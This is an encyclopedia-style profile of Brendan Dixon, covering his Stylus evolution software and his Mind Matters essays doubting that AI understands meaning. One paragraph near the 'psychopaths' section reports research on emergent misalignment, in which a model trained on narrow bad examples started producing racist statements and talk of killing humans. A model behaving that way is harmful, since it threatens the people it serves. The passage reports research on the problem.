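# Brendan Dixon: software architect and writer on artificial intelligence

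## Who is Brendan Dixon, and what software has Dixon built?

Brendan Dixon is an American software architect who writes about artificial intelligence. Nearly all of that writing appears in Mind Matters, the online publication of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, where Dixon is a fellow. Mind Matters also quotes Dixon alongside other fellows on topics such as a champion poker program and Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Dixon has reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Some readers may also know Dixon from a 2008 paper on simulated protein evolution.

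The Bradley Center belongs to the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that features of living things show the work of a designer. The scientific community does not accept that claim as science, and SMU's course page *Intelligent Design Creationism* has an entry on the scientific societies that have rejected it. The center's own mission is to persuade people that they are not machines and to put computers and AI "in proper perspective". Dixon has worked on both subjects, first writing software for the study of evolution and later essays about machines.

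### The expert system at IBM

According to the author note under Mind Matters' *Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious*, the first part of Dixon's review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, Dixon built an expert system at IBM in the 1980s to help diagnose software problems. Dixon then worked as a principal engineer and development manager at numerous start-ups and at large companies, including Microsoft and Amazon. Most of this later work had nothing to do with AI, though Dixon stayed interested in the field, according to the note. The IBM system is the only industrial project named in the note, which gives no dates after the 1980s.

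An expert system is a program that applies rules written down from what human experts say they know. Two invented rules in Dixon's line of work might run:

- If a program gets slower the longer it runs, and a restart cures it, then suspect that it fails to release memory.
- If a program fails to release memory, and the trouble began with the last update, then examine the code that the update changed.

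A user types in three facts: the program slows down, restarting helps, and the trouble started on the day of the update. The first rule applies and yields a conclusion, the second rule uses that conclusion as one of its conditions, and the result is a piece of advice. Anyone can read back the steps, but the system contains only what somebody first put into words. Nobody writes the rules for a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Instead, training on data adjusts a very large number of numerical values until the program gives useful outputs, and those values are much harder to read than a list of rules.

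Dixon wrote of the IBM work, "We failed. Miserably," in *What Chatbots Have Achieved, and What They Haven’t — and Can’t* (Mind Matters, May 2024). The team had hoped to get problem-solving rules from experts and encode them, but Dixon says people often have no clear idea of what they know until they need to use it. A good engineer may go straight to the right file after a crash, yet be unable in an interview the next day to state a rule that would have led anyone else there. Researchers of the period called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Dixon thinks large language models have largely got past it, because they extract patterns from what people have written instead of asking them.

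This is a short recollection written some forty years later, not a documented case study. Dixon does not say how many rules the system had, how its diagnoses compared with those of IBM's engineers, or whether anyone used it for real work. The explanation is plausible because so many other people building such systems had the same problem.

### The Biologic Institute and its critics

The Mind Matters note leaves out a much better documented job at the Biologic Institute, a Seattle-area research group that worked on intelligent design. The show notes to *Modeling Evolution With Stylus*, an August 2008 episode of the Discovery Institute podcast ID the Future, describe Dixon as "a programmer with the Biologic Institute".

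The Biologic Institute's programmer is probably the same Brendan Dixon, and the evidence for this is circumstantial but good. He had also worked at Microsoft, and in August 2016 the same podcast had "software engineer Brendan Dixon" on again to argue that the brain is not like a computer, in ID the Future's *Artificial Intelligence vs. the Human Brain* (2016). It is unlikely that two former Microsoft engineers with the same name both spoke for the same Seattle think tank.

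The institute drew hostile attention before it had published much. In December 2006 the magazine *New Scientist* ran an article about it by the reporter Celeste Biever, and an editorial. *New Scientist visits God Lab* summarises both, but it comes from an opponent, the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution. Biever reported a chilly reception and had difficulty getting anyone to comment. One director, George Weber, said the aim was "to challenge the scientific community on naturalism", the practice of explaining nature by natural causes alone. Weber then left the board. Douglas Axe, the senior researcher, told the magazine that Weber had misunderstood the institute's purpose, which was to show that a design perspective "can lead to better science". Axe also said the lab had nearly finished a system for studying the evolution of unusually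 lifelike artificial genes, a description that fits Stylus, the program Dixon was writing.

Despite its title, the editorial "It's still about religion" welcomed the research topics themselves. But it raised the concern that supporters of intelligent design would later cite respectable papers about unsolved problems in biology, outside the scientific literature, as evidence for a designer. It compared this to the way the tobacco and oil industries had used science. A year earlier, in the Dover case, a federal court in Pennsylvania had ruled that intelligent design was not science and that a school district could not teach it as such.

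Axe, Dixon and their colleague Ann Gauger answered in a letter that *New Scientist* printed on 13 January 2007. *My letter to New Scientist* (Musgrave, 2007) reports the contents of their letter, again from a critic's perspective. Ian Musgrave had contributed a chapter to the book *Why Intelligent Design Fails*. The three said they were convinced that intelligent design would lead to good science, and that they would discuss their projects once they had finished them. They also suggested that biology might benefit from giving up the assumption that nature can produce complex systems without intelligent input. Neurobiologists might then learn from computer designers, they said, and "systems biologists would start hanging out with systems engineers".

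Musgrave objected that the movement's scientists were only just starting on research after sixteen years. In less time, Stanley Prusiner, who proposed the then-heretical idea that a protein alone could carry an infection, had published more than 250 papers and won a Nobel Prize. Musgrave also argued that the promised collaboration already existed, pointing to a group that studied insect vision to improve robots and to engineers who design aircraft wings and antennas with algorithms modelled on evolution.

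Musgrave is clearly right on the second point, and Dixon's field supplies another example, since the neural network began as a simplified model of nerve cells. The first point was fair in early 2007, but seventeen months after the letter, the institute had published a paper in a scientific journal and put the paper's code online.

### How Stylus works

Axe, Dixon and Lu described the program in *Stylus* (2008), a paper in the open-access journal *PLoS ONE*. They took up two questions that biologists would like to answer: how far mutation can change a gene before its protein stops working, and how new protein shapes arise. A gene is a string of four chemical bases, written A, C, G and T. Cells translate it three bases at a time, with each triplet specifying one of twenty amino acids. The amino acids form a chain that folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein can do. The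 number of possible strings is far too large to search in a laboratory.

Simpler computer models already existed. Lattice models represent a protein as a chain of beads on a grid. These proteins do nothing, so modellers used some other property, usually the stability of the fold, as a substitute for usefulness. Axe and colleagues objected that one stable shape would serve every purpose in such models, while real organisms need thousands. Another program, Avida, rewarded digital organisms for performing real computing tasks, but those organisms consist of instructions and have no shape.

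They used legibility as a substitute for biological function. An English sentence is a poor model of a protein because a few random typing errors turn it into nonsense, while a natural protein can still work after a large share of its amino acids are replaced. Chinese characters tolerate more variation, since many slightly different pen movements produce a shape that people can read. Stylus turns a gene into pen movements as follows.

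1. The artificial gene looks like a bacterial one. It starts with the triplet ATG, continues with any of the 61 triplets that code for amino acids in nature, and ends with one of the three natural stop signals.
2. Each triplet specifies one of twenty vectors, which are simply arrows with a direction and a length. There are eight compass directions and three lengths: 1, about 1.65 and about 2.72. The diagonal directions lack the longest arrow, which is why the total is 20 and not 24.
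3. The program joins the arrows into a path, each one beginning where the last one ended.
4. Wherever three arrows in a row point within the same quarter of the compass, the path shows as ink. North, north-east, east would qualify. Arrows that belong to no such group stay invisible, and act as the movements of a lifted pen between strokes.
5. The program compares the inked strokes with an ideal version of one particular character, based on the Arial Unicode font, and gives a score up to 1 for a perfect match.

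Twelve kinds of error lower the score, including gaps, stray marks, and strokes with the wrong shape, size or position. To measure errors in shape, Stylus stretches each stroke to the height and width of its ideal counterpart, lays one over the other, and takes the largest distance between them. Many characters contain smaller characters, and only the internal errors of the worst-drawn one count towards the total. To see whether the scores made sense, Axe and colleagues let three characters decay from scores above 0.6 to 0.01 and printed them at intervals. The characters get harder to read as the score falls, though this is a check by eye, and the paper reports no trial with Chinese readers.

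The model makes it easy to count some things that nobody can count for real proteins. For example, the character 州 has six strokes, and it looks the same whatever order they are drawn in and whichever end each one starts from. The strokes can be drawn in 6! = 720 orders, and each can go in either of two directions, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations of directions. There are therefore 720 × 64 = 46,080 different paths to the same character. In general, a character with n strokes has 2ⁿ × n! paths, which is 3,840 for five strokes and roughly 3.7 billion for ten. Characters in common use average about ten strokes.

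Axe and colleagues treat each path as the counterpart of a different protein fold, and conclude that the folds able to do any given job vastly outnumber the jobs. This matters to arguments about evolution because a workable solution is easier to find when there are many. It does not show whether small steps lead from one solution to another, since a half-rearranged character may be illegible.

### What the 2008 experiments found

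In the first of the paper's two demonstrations, Axe and colleagues ran one gene through the program repeatedly, with a different sequence of random mutations each time. Of these mutations, 99.8% replaced a single base, and the rest added or removed a triplet. After each mutation Stylus redrew the character, kept the change if the score was at least 0.45, and otherwise undid it. Each run ended after a million attempted mutations. This took under five minutes of processor time and, by the paper's estimate, corresponds to a few hundred million years for a bacterium.

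The ten resulting genes all still drew the original character, but any two of them shared only 22 to 30% of their sequence, and only one arrow remained unchanged in all ten. Real proteins in that range fall into what biologists call the twilight zone, where comparing sequences is no longer a reliable way to detect common descent. The invisible pen movements had changed more than the strokes, much as the loose loops of a protein change more than its regular sections.

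In the second demonstration, Axe and colleagues measured the effects of single mutations by applying 100,000 random one-base changes to each of the ten genes. They set the required score at a perfect 1.0 so that every change would fail, and the program would record the damage, undo the change and try the next. Just under 75% of the changes altered an arrow. Of those, about 3.7% cut the score to a tenth or less, close to the 5% of amino-acid changes that had disabled a bacterial enzyme in earlier laboratory work. The most common result was a loss of 5% or less.

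The match is partly built in. The table that assigns triplets to arrows was designed to soften the effect of mutations, as the natural genetic code does, and the authors chose their measure of shape distortion after another one had left some characters too little room to vary. The figures therefore show that the model behaves reasonably, which is all the paper needs, but they are not findings about evolution. In neither experiment did the authors try to turn a gene for one character into a gene for another, which is the step at issue in the dispute over intelligent design. The paper mentions routes to new folds only as a question that Stylus could help with.

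According to the journal, Axe conceived the model, designed and ran the experiments, analysed the data and wrote the text. Dixon designed and developed the software, and Lu tested it. The Biologic Institute funded the work. Dixon therefore deserves neither credit nor blame for the biological argument. Dixon's software provided a working scoring engine, a scripting language for specifying mutations and selection rules, and reports that let researchers click through a gene's history.

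The code was open to anyone. The project page, the Biologic Institute's *Biologic Stylus* (2008), lists C++ and Python as the languages and 16 April 2008 as the registration date, one day after the journal accepted the paper. The Biologic Institute's *Inscribe*, a companion tool for tracing characters and generating starter genes, depended on Adobe Flash, which Adobe retired in 2020. The Stylus page has no user reviews and the Inscribe repository has no forks (copies other programmers make to build on), which are weak signs that outsiders made little use of the software.

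Dixon presented Stylus to a friendlier audience in the two podcast episodes of August 2008. In the second, Dixon explained on ID the Future how the program came about and where listeners could inspect the code. The notes to the first episode come close to what the *New Scientist* editorial had predicted. The journal article is a sober piece about modelling, and its discussion makes no case for a designer. The podcast presented the same program as a way to find out what evolution "can and cannot do", and the notes raise the question of whether evolution will prove able to explain life on earth, without claiming that Stylus had answered it.

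## How did Dixon come to write about AI, and what did the early articles say?

Dixon was writing about AI by August 2016, on the Discovery Institute's site Evolution News & Science Today. "Artificial Intelligence and Its Limits" came out on 2 August. An essay on language followed two weeks later, and one on machines and morality in October. Salvo's *It Comes Naturally*, a 2018 magazine article on what supporters of intelligent design think of AI, quotes all three. It also describes Dixon as a programmer "of the BioLogic Institute", so the writer on AI and the programmer of Stylus are almost certainly the same person.

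In the language essay Dixon explained why computers beat people at chess and Go. Both are "perfect information" games, in which the rules never change and each player sees the whole board. Language is different, Dixon said, because words are vague and people argue about what they mean. The distinction is real, but in 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at Texas hold 'em poker, where players hide their cards. Dixon then pointed to another difference, telling Mind Matters that a technique that searches to the end of a game cannot help a self-driving car, because most real decisions have no such end.

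In the first essay, Dixon wanted deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to help radiologists read mammograms and banks spot fraud, with a person reviewing the results. He gave two interviews to the institute's podcast that same month. The first, on 18 August, was about the comparison between the brain and the computer, which Dixon considered "grossly insufficient", according to the notes. He also recommended caution about AI. The second, ID the Future's *Artificial Intelligence vs. the Human Brain, pt. 2* (2016), was about autonomous machines.

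### The Walter Bradley Center and Mind Matters

The Discovery Institute launched the Walter Bradley Center in Seattle on 11 July 2018, almost two years after these essays, so Dixon's views already matched the center's when he arrived. The center is named after Walter Bradley, an engineering professor who had taught at Texas A&M and Baylor and had long argued that life shows evidence of intelligence. Its director is Robert J. Marks, an electrical and computer engineer at Baylor University in Texas. He still held the post in May 2023, when he described more than thirty years of work on neural networks in Mind Matters' podcast *AI* (2023).

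William Dembski, a leading theorist of intelligent design, wrote the main launch speech, which Marks read out in his absence. In *How Humans Can Thrive in a World of Increasing Automation*, Dembski gave the center two jobs. It would argue that human and machine intelligence differ in kind, and it would help people live well with automation through better education, healthier use of digital devices, technology suited to poorer countries, and new businesses. He said the center's success would depend on the second job.

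For the first job, Dembski offered his own argument. He said that every AI success so far had solved one narrow problem, while general intelligence would need a "master algorithm" that could pick the right method for any situation, and nobody had made any progress towards one. He also thought mathematics ruled out such an algorithm, citing the No Free Lunch theorems of David Wolpert and Bill Macready. Roughly, these show that no search method beats any other on average across all possible problems, so a method that does well must suit the problems it is used on.

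The theorems are sound, but they do not support Dembski's conclusion. The problems people care about are a tiny, highly patterned subset of all possible problems, and one method can work well on a great many of them. A single large language model can now translate a letter, write a program and explain a tax form, without any master algorithm choosing between specialised programs.

Mind Matters, the center's podcast and news site, started at about the same time, with the science journalist Denyse O'Leary editing the written part. In October 2018 it quoted Dixon's two-year-old essay on morality at length, and Dixon's own articles began the next month. The notes under the first two articles call Dixon a software architect, and only later notes mention a fellowship. Judging by what the center has published, a fellow appears to write articles and comment on news stories when the editors want several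 opinions. There is no sign that Dixon's title involves a laboratory or a research programme.

### How much Dixon has published

The author archive at Mind Matters lists between sixty and seventy articles by Dixon. About sixty of them date from between November 2018 and spring 2020, which is more than three a month. Dixon wrote at least fifteen between January and spring 2020. Many were short responses to the news, on subjects such as pizza-making robots, computer-generated jazz and Boeing's failed attempt to automate the assembly of aircraft bodies.

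The archive then has nothing by Dixon for four years, until a single article on chatbots in May 2024. A four-part book review followed in October 2025, and another article on chatbots in December 2025 was still the newest item in June 2026. "Regular contributor" fairly describes Dixon up to the spring of 2020, but "occasional contributor" fits the period since, with six articles in six years.

Dixon wrote nearly all of the early work before most people had used a large language model, which matters when judging it. He was not writing for Mind Matters when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

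### Was an AI winter coming?

In *AI Winter Is Coming* (Mind Matters, 2018), Dixon asked whether another AI winter was on its way, meaning a period when disappointed expectations reduce funding and interest in the field. Despite the title, he answered, "I don't believe so."

Dixon reasoned that earlier AI winters came because the technology did not work. Expert systems lacked real expertise, and translation programs could not translate. Some products of the 2010s had failed too, and Dixon named Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and then disappointed in medicine. But Dixon argued that other products were doing useful work on real data, and that people would keep paying for them.

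Dixon also predicted that spectacular results would come less often. Neural networks were an old idea, he wrote, and had become useful only because of massive increases in data and computing power. Those increases were now close to the limit of what they could achieve. He expected the public to stop noticing AI while it went on making decisions about their lives.

The first forecast was right and the second was wrong. Investors have put far more money into AI since 2018 than before, and the public is still paying attention. A good part of the progress came from the approach Dixon thought was nearly exhausted, as developers built much larger networks and trained them on much more text. New training methods also contributed, but the approach was not close to its limits in 2018.

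A year later Dixon misremembered the article. In Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* (2019), subtitled "It's nice to be right once in a while", he wrote that he had expected the hype to lead to another winter, but he had written the opposite. The new evidence came from *Wired*'s report on NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had compared the field to a dog that has caught the car. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, complained that a system with superhuman skill at one video game could not play any other. Facebook's head of AI said that just building bigger systems would hit a wall, and in many ways already had.

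So Dixon was not alone in expecting a slowdown. But the researchers wanted new techniques, perhaps inspired more by biology, and Dixon doubted that those would help either. He thought the field's basic mistake was believing that human intelligence came from an undirected process and that AI could therefore "just continue to happen", and he concluded that only a mind can create a mind.

This does not follow from a disappointing year in engineering. The pace of AI progress has little to do with whether the mind evolved. If slow progress in 2019 were evidence against it, the fast progress since then would be evidence for it. Dixon's principle also would not rule out machine minds, because the engineers who build AI systems have minds themselves.

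Dixon's position had shifted again by January 2020, when he wrote in Mind Matters' *So Is an AI Winter Really Coming This Time?* that he expected neither a winter nor "Robot Overlords". He argued that AI would not turn people into the serfs of a machine, just as tractors and diggers had not stopped them from using their arms. He thought deep learning would endure as a flexible way of matching patterns, but that nothing even close to surpassing human intelligence was coming. His description of deep learning was too modest, and his prediction has aged badly. AI systems are still not better than people at everything, but they have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

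### François Chollet and the "superintelligence myth"

Dixon had already given a reason for ruling out superintelligence in *The “superintelligent AI myth”* (Mind Matters, 2018). The article starts from an essay by François Chollet, then a deep learning researcher at Google. Chollet argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a slightly better one until the result is far beyond human understanding.

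As Dixon retells it, Chollet argues that greater intelligence does not always bring greater achievement. People with IQs above 170 have mostly led unremarkable lives, while the physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126. Above about 130, extra IQ seems to make little difference. Achievement depends much more on having a human body and on the surrounding culture. Children who grow up among animals, without human company, never fully acquire language.

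Dixon agreed with Chollet, then asked where the body's built-in abilities and the culture came from. An eye is useless without a nervous system and a mind to interpret what it sees. Dixon also asked who made the first culture if people need culture to use their intelligence. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem that Chollet had raised but not solved. He also called superintelligence a substitute god for people uncomfortable with traditional theism.

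Biologists usually answer puzzles of this kind by saying that the parts developed together. A patch of light-sensitive cells with a crude nerve connection is somewhat useful to an animal, and improving either part makes the other more useful. But Dixon's puzzle is about the origin of human intelligence, so even if it had no answer, it would leave open how far machines can go. An AI gets human culture from everything people have written down, so it does not need to invent culture from nothing.

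Chollet's own argument is more relevant, but the IQ figures are weak evidence for it. They only compare people, who all have similar brains and the same number of hours in the day. A program can run as thousands of copies at once, and we learn little about that from comparing Feynman with a cleverer physicist.

### Self-driving cars

Dixon forecast best when he doubted other people's deadlines. The 2018 article on AI winters opens with a passage from *Popular Science* reporting that Elon Musk had promised a fully autonomous car for 2018, General Motors for 2019 and Ford for 2021. All three missed their deadlines. In another early article, listed at Mind Matters as "News from the Real World of Self-Driving Taxis: Not Yet", Dixon pointed out that Waymo, Google's sister company, still put a human in every "robotaxi" because common road conditions confused the cars.

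In spring 2020 Dixon reported the closure of Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck company that CNBC had listed among the world's 100 most promising start-ups a year earlier. Its chief executive, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, blamed the technology, saying that machine learning "doesn't live up to the hype". His statement was strong evidence of the technology's limits, because founders can more easily blame a company's failure on other things.

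"Not yet" was right, but not for long. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public around Phoenix in October 2020, within months of the Starsky article, and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. Dixon had never said that driverless taxis were impossible, so this does not refute him. But the gap between promise and product was mostly a delay in this case, which weakens the broader lesson he drew, that such gaps showed something lasting about the difference between machines and minds.

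When researchers at the security company McAfee altered a road sign and tricked a driver-assistance system into accelerating sharply, Dixon wrote that machine vision would become harder to fool over time. He added that a fooled human would still make better decisions than a fooled machine, because the human has common sense. Testing that claim requires counting crashes, since it is about accident rates as much as about minds.

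### Can a machine make a moral decision?

Dixon's October 2016 essay was about the Moral Machine, an online survey by researchers at MIT. The survey showed visitors thirteen scenes in which a self-driving car could not stop and had to hit one of two groups, who might be old or young, law-abiding or criminal, passengers or pedestrians. Dixon took the survey and found it a caricature, with "no shades of gray or degrees of hurt".

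It went on to collect forty million decisions from 2.3 million people. Mind Matters' *There is no universal moral machine* (2018) reported that the results differed between countries: Finns were more willing than Nigerians to hit a jaywalker, and people in China and Japan were more inclined to spare the old over the young.

In March 2020 the researchers defended the survey in a computing journal, and Dixon replied in Mind Matters with *The “Moral Machine” Is Bad News for AI Ethics* (2020). The researchers said that realistic crashes involve too many factors to show which ones influence people's judgement. Dixon answered that the difficulty of the real problem does not make a fictional one a useful substitute. The researchers conceded that people often act differently from how they say they would, but thought a considered answer was better than a split-second reaction. Dixon replied that he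 would trust the quarterback on the field over someone watching the game.

The first reply is a good one if anyone intends to use the survey to program cars. It is weaker as a criticism of the survey as psychology, because psychologists normally simplify situations to isolate one factor. The quarterback comparison fails because a driverless car has no driver to make decisions in the moment. Somebody away from the road has to decide in advance how the car will behave, as legislators do when they write traffic laws.

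Several philosophers share Dixon's main complaint but not his view of the mind. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (Jaques 2019) called the trolley problem, the thought experiment behind the survey, "precisely the wrong tool" for questions about self-driving cars. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix 2022) argued that engineers who use such dilemmas to validate their algorithms have misunderstood what the dilemmas are for. Philosophers invented them to probe moral principles, and dilemmas with no agreed answer are a poor test of an algorithm.

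Dixon went further, arguing that laws contain principles, which people apply with their minds. A machine has no mind, he said, so its makers can only train it on millions of examples and hope it picks up the right lesson. That was a reasonable description of a self-driving car in 2020. It fits current language models less well, because a developer can write a principle in plain English and get sensible behaviour in cases that nobody listed. Dixon could reply that the model is not really applying the principle, because it has no mind. But then his claim would imply nothing about how the machine will behave, and the practical conclusion would need some other support.

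Dixon wanted society to test, license and certify autonomous machines before their makers release them, as it does with drivers, bridge engineers and beauticians. He also insisted that makers remain responsible for their machines. Both proposals make sense whether or not machines have minds, because machines make dangerous mistakes either way.

### "All AI's Are Psychopaths"

Dixon's best-known headline, *All AI’s Are Psychopaths* (2020), appeared in Mind Matters the same month. He began with small children, who ask "why?" all day long, and said that AI can neither ask nor answer that question. His evidence was an MIT experiment reported in *Wired*. Researchers trained leading deep learning systems on a simple virtual world with a few moving objects, then questioned them about it. The systems correctly answered about 90% of questions that asked them to recognise something, such as an object's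 colour, but about 10% of questions about cause and effect. A hybrid system with more hand-built parts reasoned better, though one of its creators warned that it was brittle and would not scale well.

Dixon added that we sometimes use the word "psychopath" for a person who cannot understand the implications of moral choices. He argued that AI cannot understand them either and has no conscience, so people must not leave it to make moral decisions alone.

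Nerantzi (2025), a legal scholar at the European University Institute, examined the headline's comparison in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology* that misprints Dixon's name as "Nixon". Nerantzi found some merit in the comparison, because psychopaths and AI agents both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and both can be good at choosing effective means to a goal. But the causes differ, since a psychopath is a conscious human being with an emotional deficit, while there is not enough evidence that an AI feels anything.

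This is nearly the reverse of Dixon's version. Dixon's psychopath does not understand the consequences of its actions, while Nerantzi's understands them very well and does not care. Nerantzi's version is closer to what psychologists mean by a high-functioning psychopath, and it is a more serious worry. It has also held up better, because AI systems have become much better at reasoning about consequences since 2020.

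The comparison is also hard to reconcile with Dixon's view of responsibility. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible for their crimes. Nerantzi describes a school of thought in which criminal responsibility depends on whether a community treats someone as able to follow its rules, regardless of what goes on inside them. On that view, a future society could also hold an AI responsible, which Dixon wants to avoid.

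Later research supports the call for human oversight, but for a different reason than Dixon's argument about minds. A language model given a narrow set of bad examples can start behaving badly in general, which researchers call "emergent misalignment". Roshni Lulla, a doctoral candidate in psychology at the University of Southern California, told USC Dornsife about a model that was given the wrong capital for Germany and then "said really racist things and started talking about killing humans".

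### Warnings about hiring and medicine

Dixon's warnings about particular uses of AI have held up better than his forecasts. One of the clearest, in his 2018 article on AI winters, concerned a hospital AI system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as at low risk of complications if doctors sent them home. The records showed that such patients did well, but that was because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, and the system could not identify the treatment as the reason. Nobody followed the system's advice, which would have deprived these patients of the care that produced the good results.

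The same article covered a tool that Amazon built to screen job applications and then dropped after finding that it was biased against women. Dixon expected other companies' systems to contain similar undiscovered biases. In early 2020 he criticised hiring products that assess candidates by their facial expressions, arguing that a correlation between facial expressions and good work does not show that one causes the other.

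Dixon's last article before the four-year gap, as summarised in the archive at Mind Matters, dealt with claims that AI beats doctors at diagnosis. A review in the *British Medical Journal* of 83 studies of deep learning on medical images had found that only two were randomised. Randomising means deciding by chance which patients get the AI-assisted reading, so that the two groups are alike in other ways. Without it, a program may look good because it had easier cases. Better trials can answer this criticism of the evidence, whether or not a machine could ever have a mind.

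## Why does Dixon say that language models do not understand?

Dixon argues that a language model works with units that have no meaning, so nothing it does with them can amount to understanding. In his early articles, he said that machines have no minds but wrote little about how language models work. He explained this after ChatGPT appeared, most fully in *Fearing the Terminator* (Mind Matters, October 2025), the second part of his review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book.

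### How a model catches patterns

Dixon calls neural networks "pattern catchers". The order of subject, verb and object in an English sentence is a pattern, the structure of a paragraph is a pattern of patterns, and an author's voice is a pattern one level higher. A network's numbers, more than a trillion of them in some models, start out random, and training adjusts them to reflect correlations in the data.

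Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, which Dixon puts at three or four characters each. He describes them as a compromise between whole words and single letters. A network that worked with whole words would treat "word" and "words" as different items and need much more data to connect them. One that worked with single letters would, he says, need more text than humanity has ever produced. Each token has a long list of numbers attached, like coordinates on a map with many dimensions. Training moves correlated tokens closer together, so "dog" ends up near "cat".

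Dixon's May 2024 article in Mind Matters has the standard illustration: subtract male from king, add female, and you get queen. Two invented coordinates are enough to show how this works. Let the first measure how royal a word is, and let the second run from 1 for male to −1 for female. Then king is (1, 1), male is (0, 1) and female is (0, −1), so

king − male + female = (1, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (1, −1)

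and (1, −1) is where queen belongs. Real coordinates have no labels, there are thousands of them, and the sum lands near queen, not exactly on it.

Dixon then argues that words carry meaning and tokens mostly do not. He illustrates this by splitting "therapist" into "thera" and "pist", which mean nothing on their own, though he says ChatGPT probably splits the word differently. Since a model receives only tokens, he argues, it can learn only the correlations between them. He says these correlations come close enough to meaning to be useful but "can never carry true meaning", and that without meaning there is no reasoning and no mind.

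In the review, Dixon uses this argument to answer the claim that engineers grow modern AI rather than craft it. He prefers the word "gathered", because training follows a well-defined process that extracts correlations from text. But he accepts that engineers do not know what the resulting numbers mean and cannot trace which of them produced a given answer, which is most of what worries people about the word "grown".

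### Do meaningless pieces rule out meaning?

The argument fails at the step from tokens to the whole model. The letter t means nothing, and neither does the sound it stands for, yet people get meaning from novels and conversations made entirely of such parts. A whole often has properties that its parts lack. Dixon needs to explain why meaning cannot arise when a system combines tokens, but he says only that it is impossible "by definition".

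He could reply that readers supply the meaning from their own experience. Someone who reads "therapist" has met people and had troubles, while a model has only had text. This is a serious reply, but it doesn't depend on tokens, since it would apply equally to a model that read whole words.

Many tokens are whole words, though Dixon is right that some are meaningless pieces. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives examples from Meta's Llama 2. "Fish" is a single token, while "northeastern" is split into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", which have nothing to do with north or east. "Hawaii" is two tokens with a capital letter and four without. If meaningless tokens prevented understanding, a model should understand "fish" but not "northeastern", and should know more about Hawaii when the name is capitalized, but Dixon does not claim anything like this.

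The October 2025 article is also in tension with the one from May 2024, where Dixon wrote that training "captures the semantics of words". Semantics is meaning, yet in October he wrote that these systems never capture meaning as we understand it. The two claims are compatible if by "semantics" he meant only how words relate to one another, as in the king and queen example. But then he needs to explain what else meaning consists of, and neither article does.

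### What happens to the pieces inside a model

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took 8,933 English words that Llama 2 normally reads as single tokens and forced the model to read each one in two pieces, such as "ta" and "ble" for "table". They compared the model's internal state near the end of the network with its state when it read the same word whole. A score near 1 on this comparison means that the model has rebuilt the word from its pieces.

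The rebuilding mostly starts in the second of the model's 32 layers and has two stages. A mechanism called attention carries a signal from the first piece to the last, and the next part of the layer combines that signal with the last piece. To check that the signal causes the rebuilding, Busigin and Pinter took it from a run on "po" and "or" and inserted it into a run on "err" and "or". The model's later state then resembled its state for "poor" instead of "error". They found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families.

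This contradicts the premise that a model has only tokens to work with. The coordinates Dixon describes are a starting position, which later layers revise according to the surrounding text. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) had already found evidence that models hold an internal lexicon with more words than the list of tokens.

The rebuilding sometimes fails, which supports Dixon's argument. "Fo" plus "lder" scored 0.94, but "fo" plus "od" scored only 0.51. When the researchers split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model apparently took the "d" for the start of a new word and predicted endings that would make "draft" or "diet". A person who had understood the word would be unlikely to get confused by the split. The researchers forced these splits on words the model normally reads whole, so the results are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary use. They do show that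 the rebuilding is fallible and depends on the particular pieces.

Dixon could also fall back on the claim that a rebuilt word is just another bundle of correlations. An experiment with nonsense words helps show how much correlations can do. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a text with made-up words, but kept the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ing". (Agüera y Arcas is the Google researcher who compared the field to a dog that has caught the car.) A model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair".

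They also tried a sports report on the day it came out, so no model could have trained on it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that a player with "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" had made 88 receptions for 884 yards, and that the passage was about an American football contract. It got both teams wrong. It also turned seven years of "relative mediocrity" into seasons of "steady growth", although the nonsense contained no clue as to which was right.

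Dixon says that prompts far from the captured patterns often produce much worse answers, and it is hard to get much further from ordinary text than this. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas agree with him that the models match patterns, but they regard pattern matching as an ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. They have published only illustrations so far, with the full results still to come, but the illustrations are enough to show that a system that learns "only correlations" can do much more than the phrase suggests.

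Dixon's remaining argument is about experience. He says a model can place dogs near cats without "knowing" anything about dogs, cats or animals in general. Other critics have made similar points, calling language models "stochastic parrots" or, in the writer Ted Chiang's image, a blurry JPEG of the web. Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* (2025) described the question as hotly debated. Dixon would have a stronger position if he dropped the argument about tokens and argued that understanding requires living among the things words refer to. He would then have to say whether a model that also trains on pictures and sound has some of what is missing, and how anyone could tell true meaning from a very good approximation.

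### The apples and oranges

In *The Chatbots’ Most Dangerous Correlations* (Mind Matters, December 2025), Dixon offers a puzzle as evidence that readers can check themselves. Sally has 122,291,744 apples, Eddy has 9,264,852 oranges, and Bobby has 3,745 more apples than Eddy. How many apples does Bobby have? ChatGPT added 3,745 to 9,264,852 and answered 9,268,597.

The addition is correct, but the answer does not follow. Bobby has 3,745 more apples than Eddy, and the puzzle doesn't give the number of apples Eddy has. If Eddy has ten, Bobby has 3,755. The best answer is that the number depends on how many apples Eddy has, perhaps with a note that it would be 3,745 if Eddy has only oranges. ChatGPT instead changed the question to 3,745 more apples "than Eddy has oranges". Sally's apples are irrelevant.

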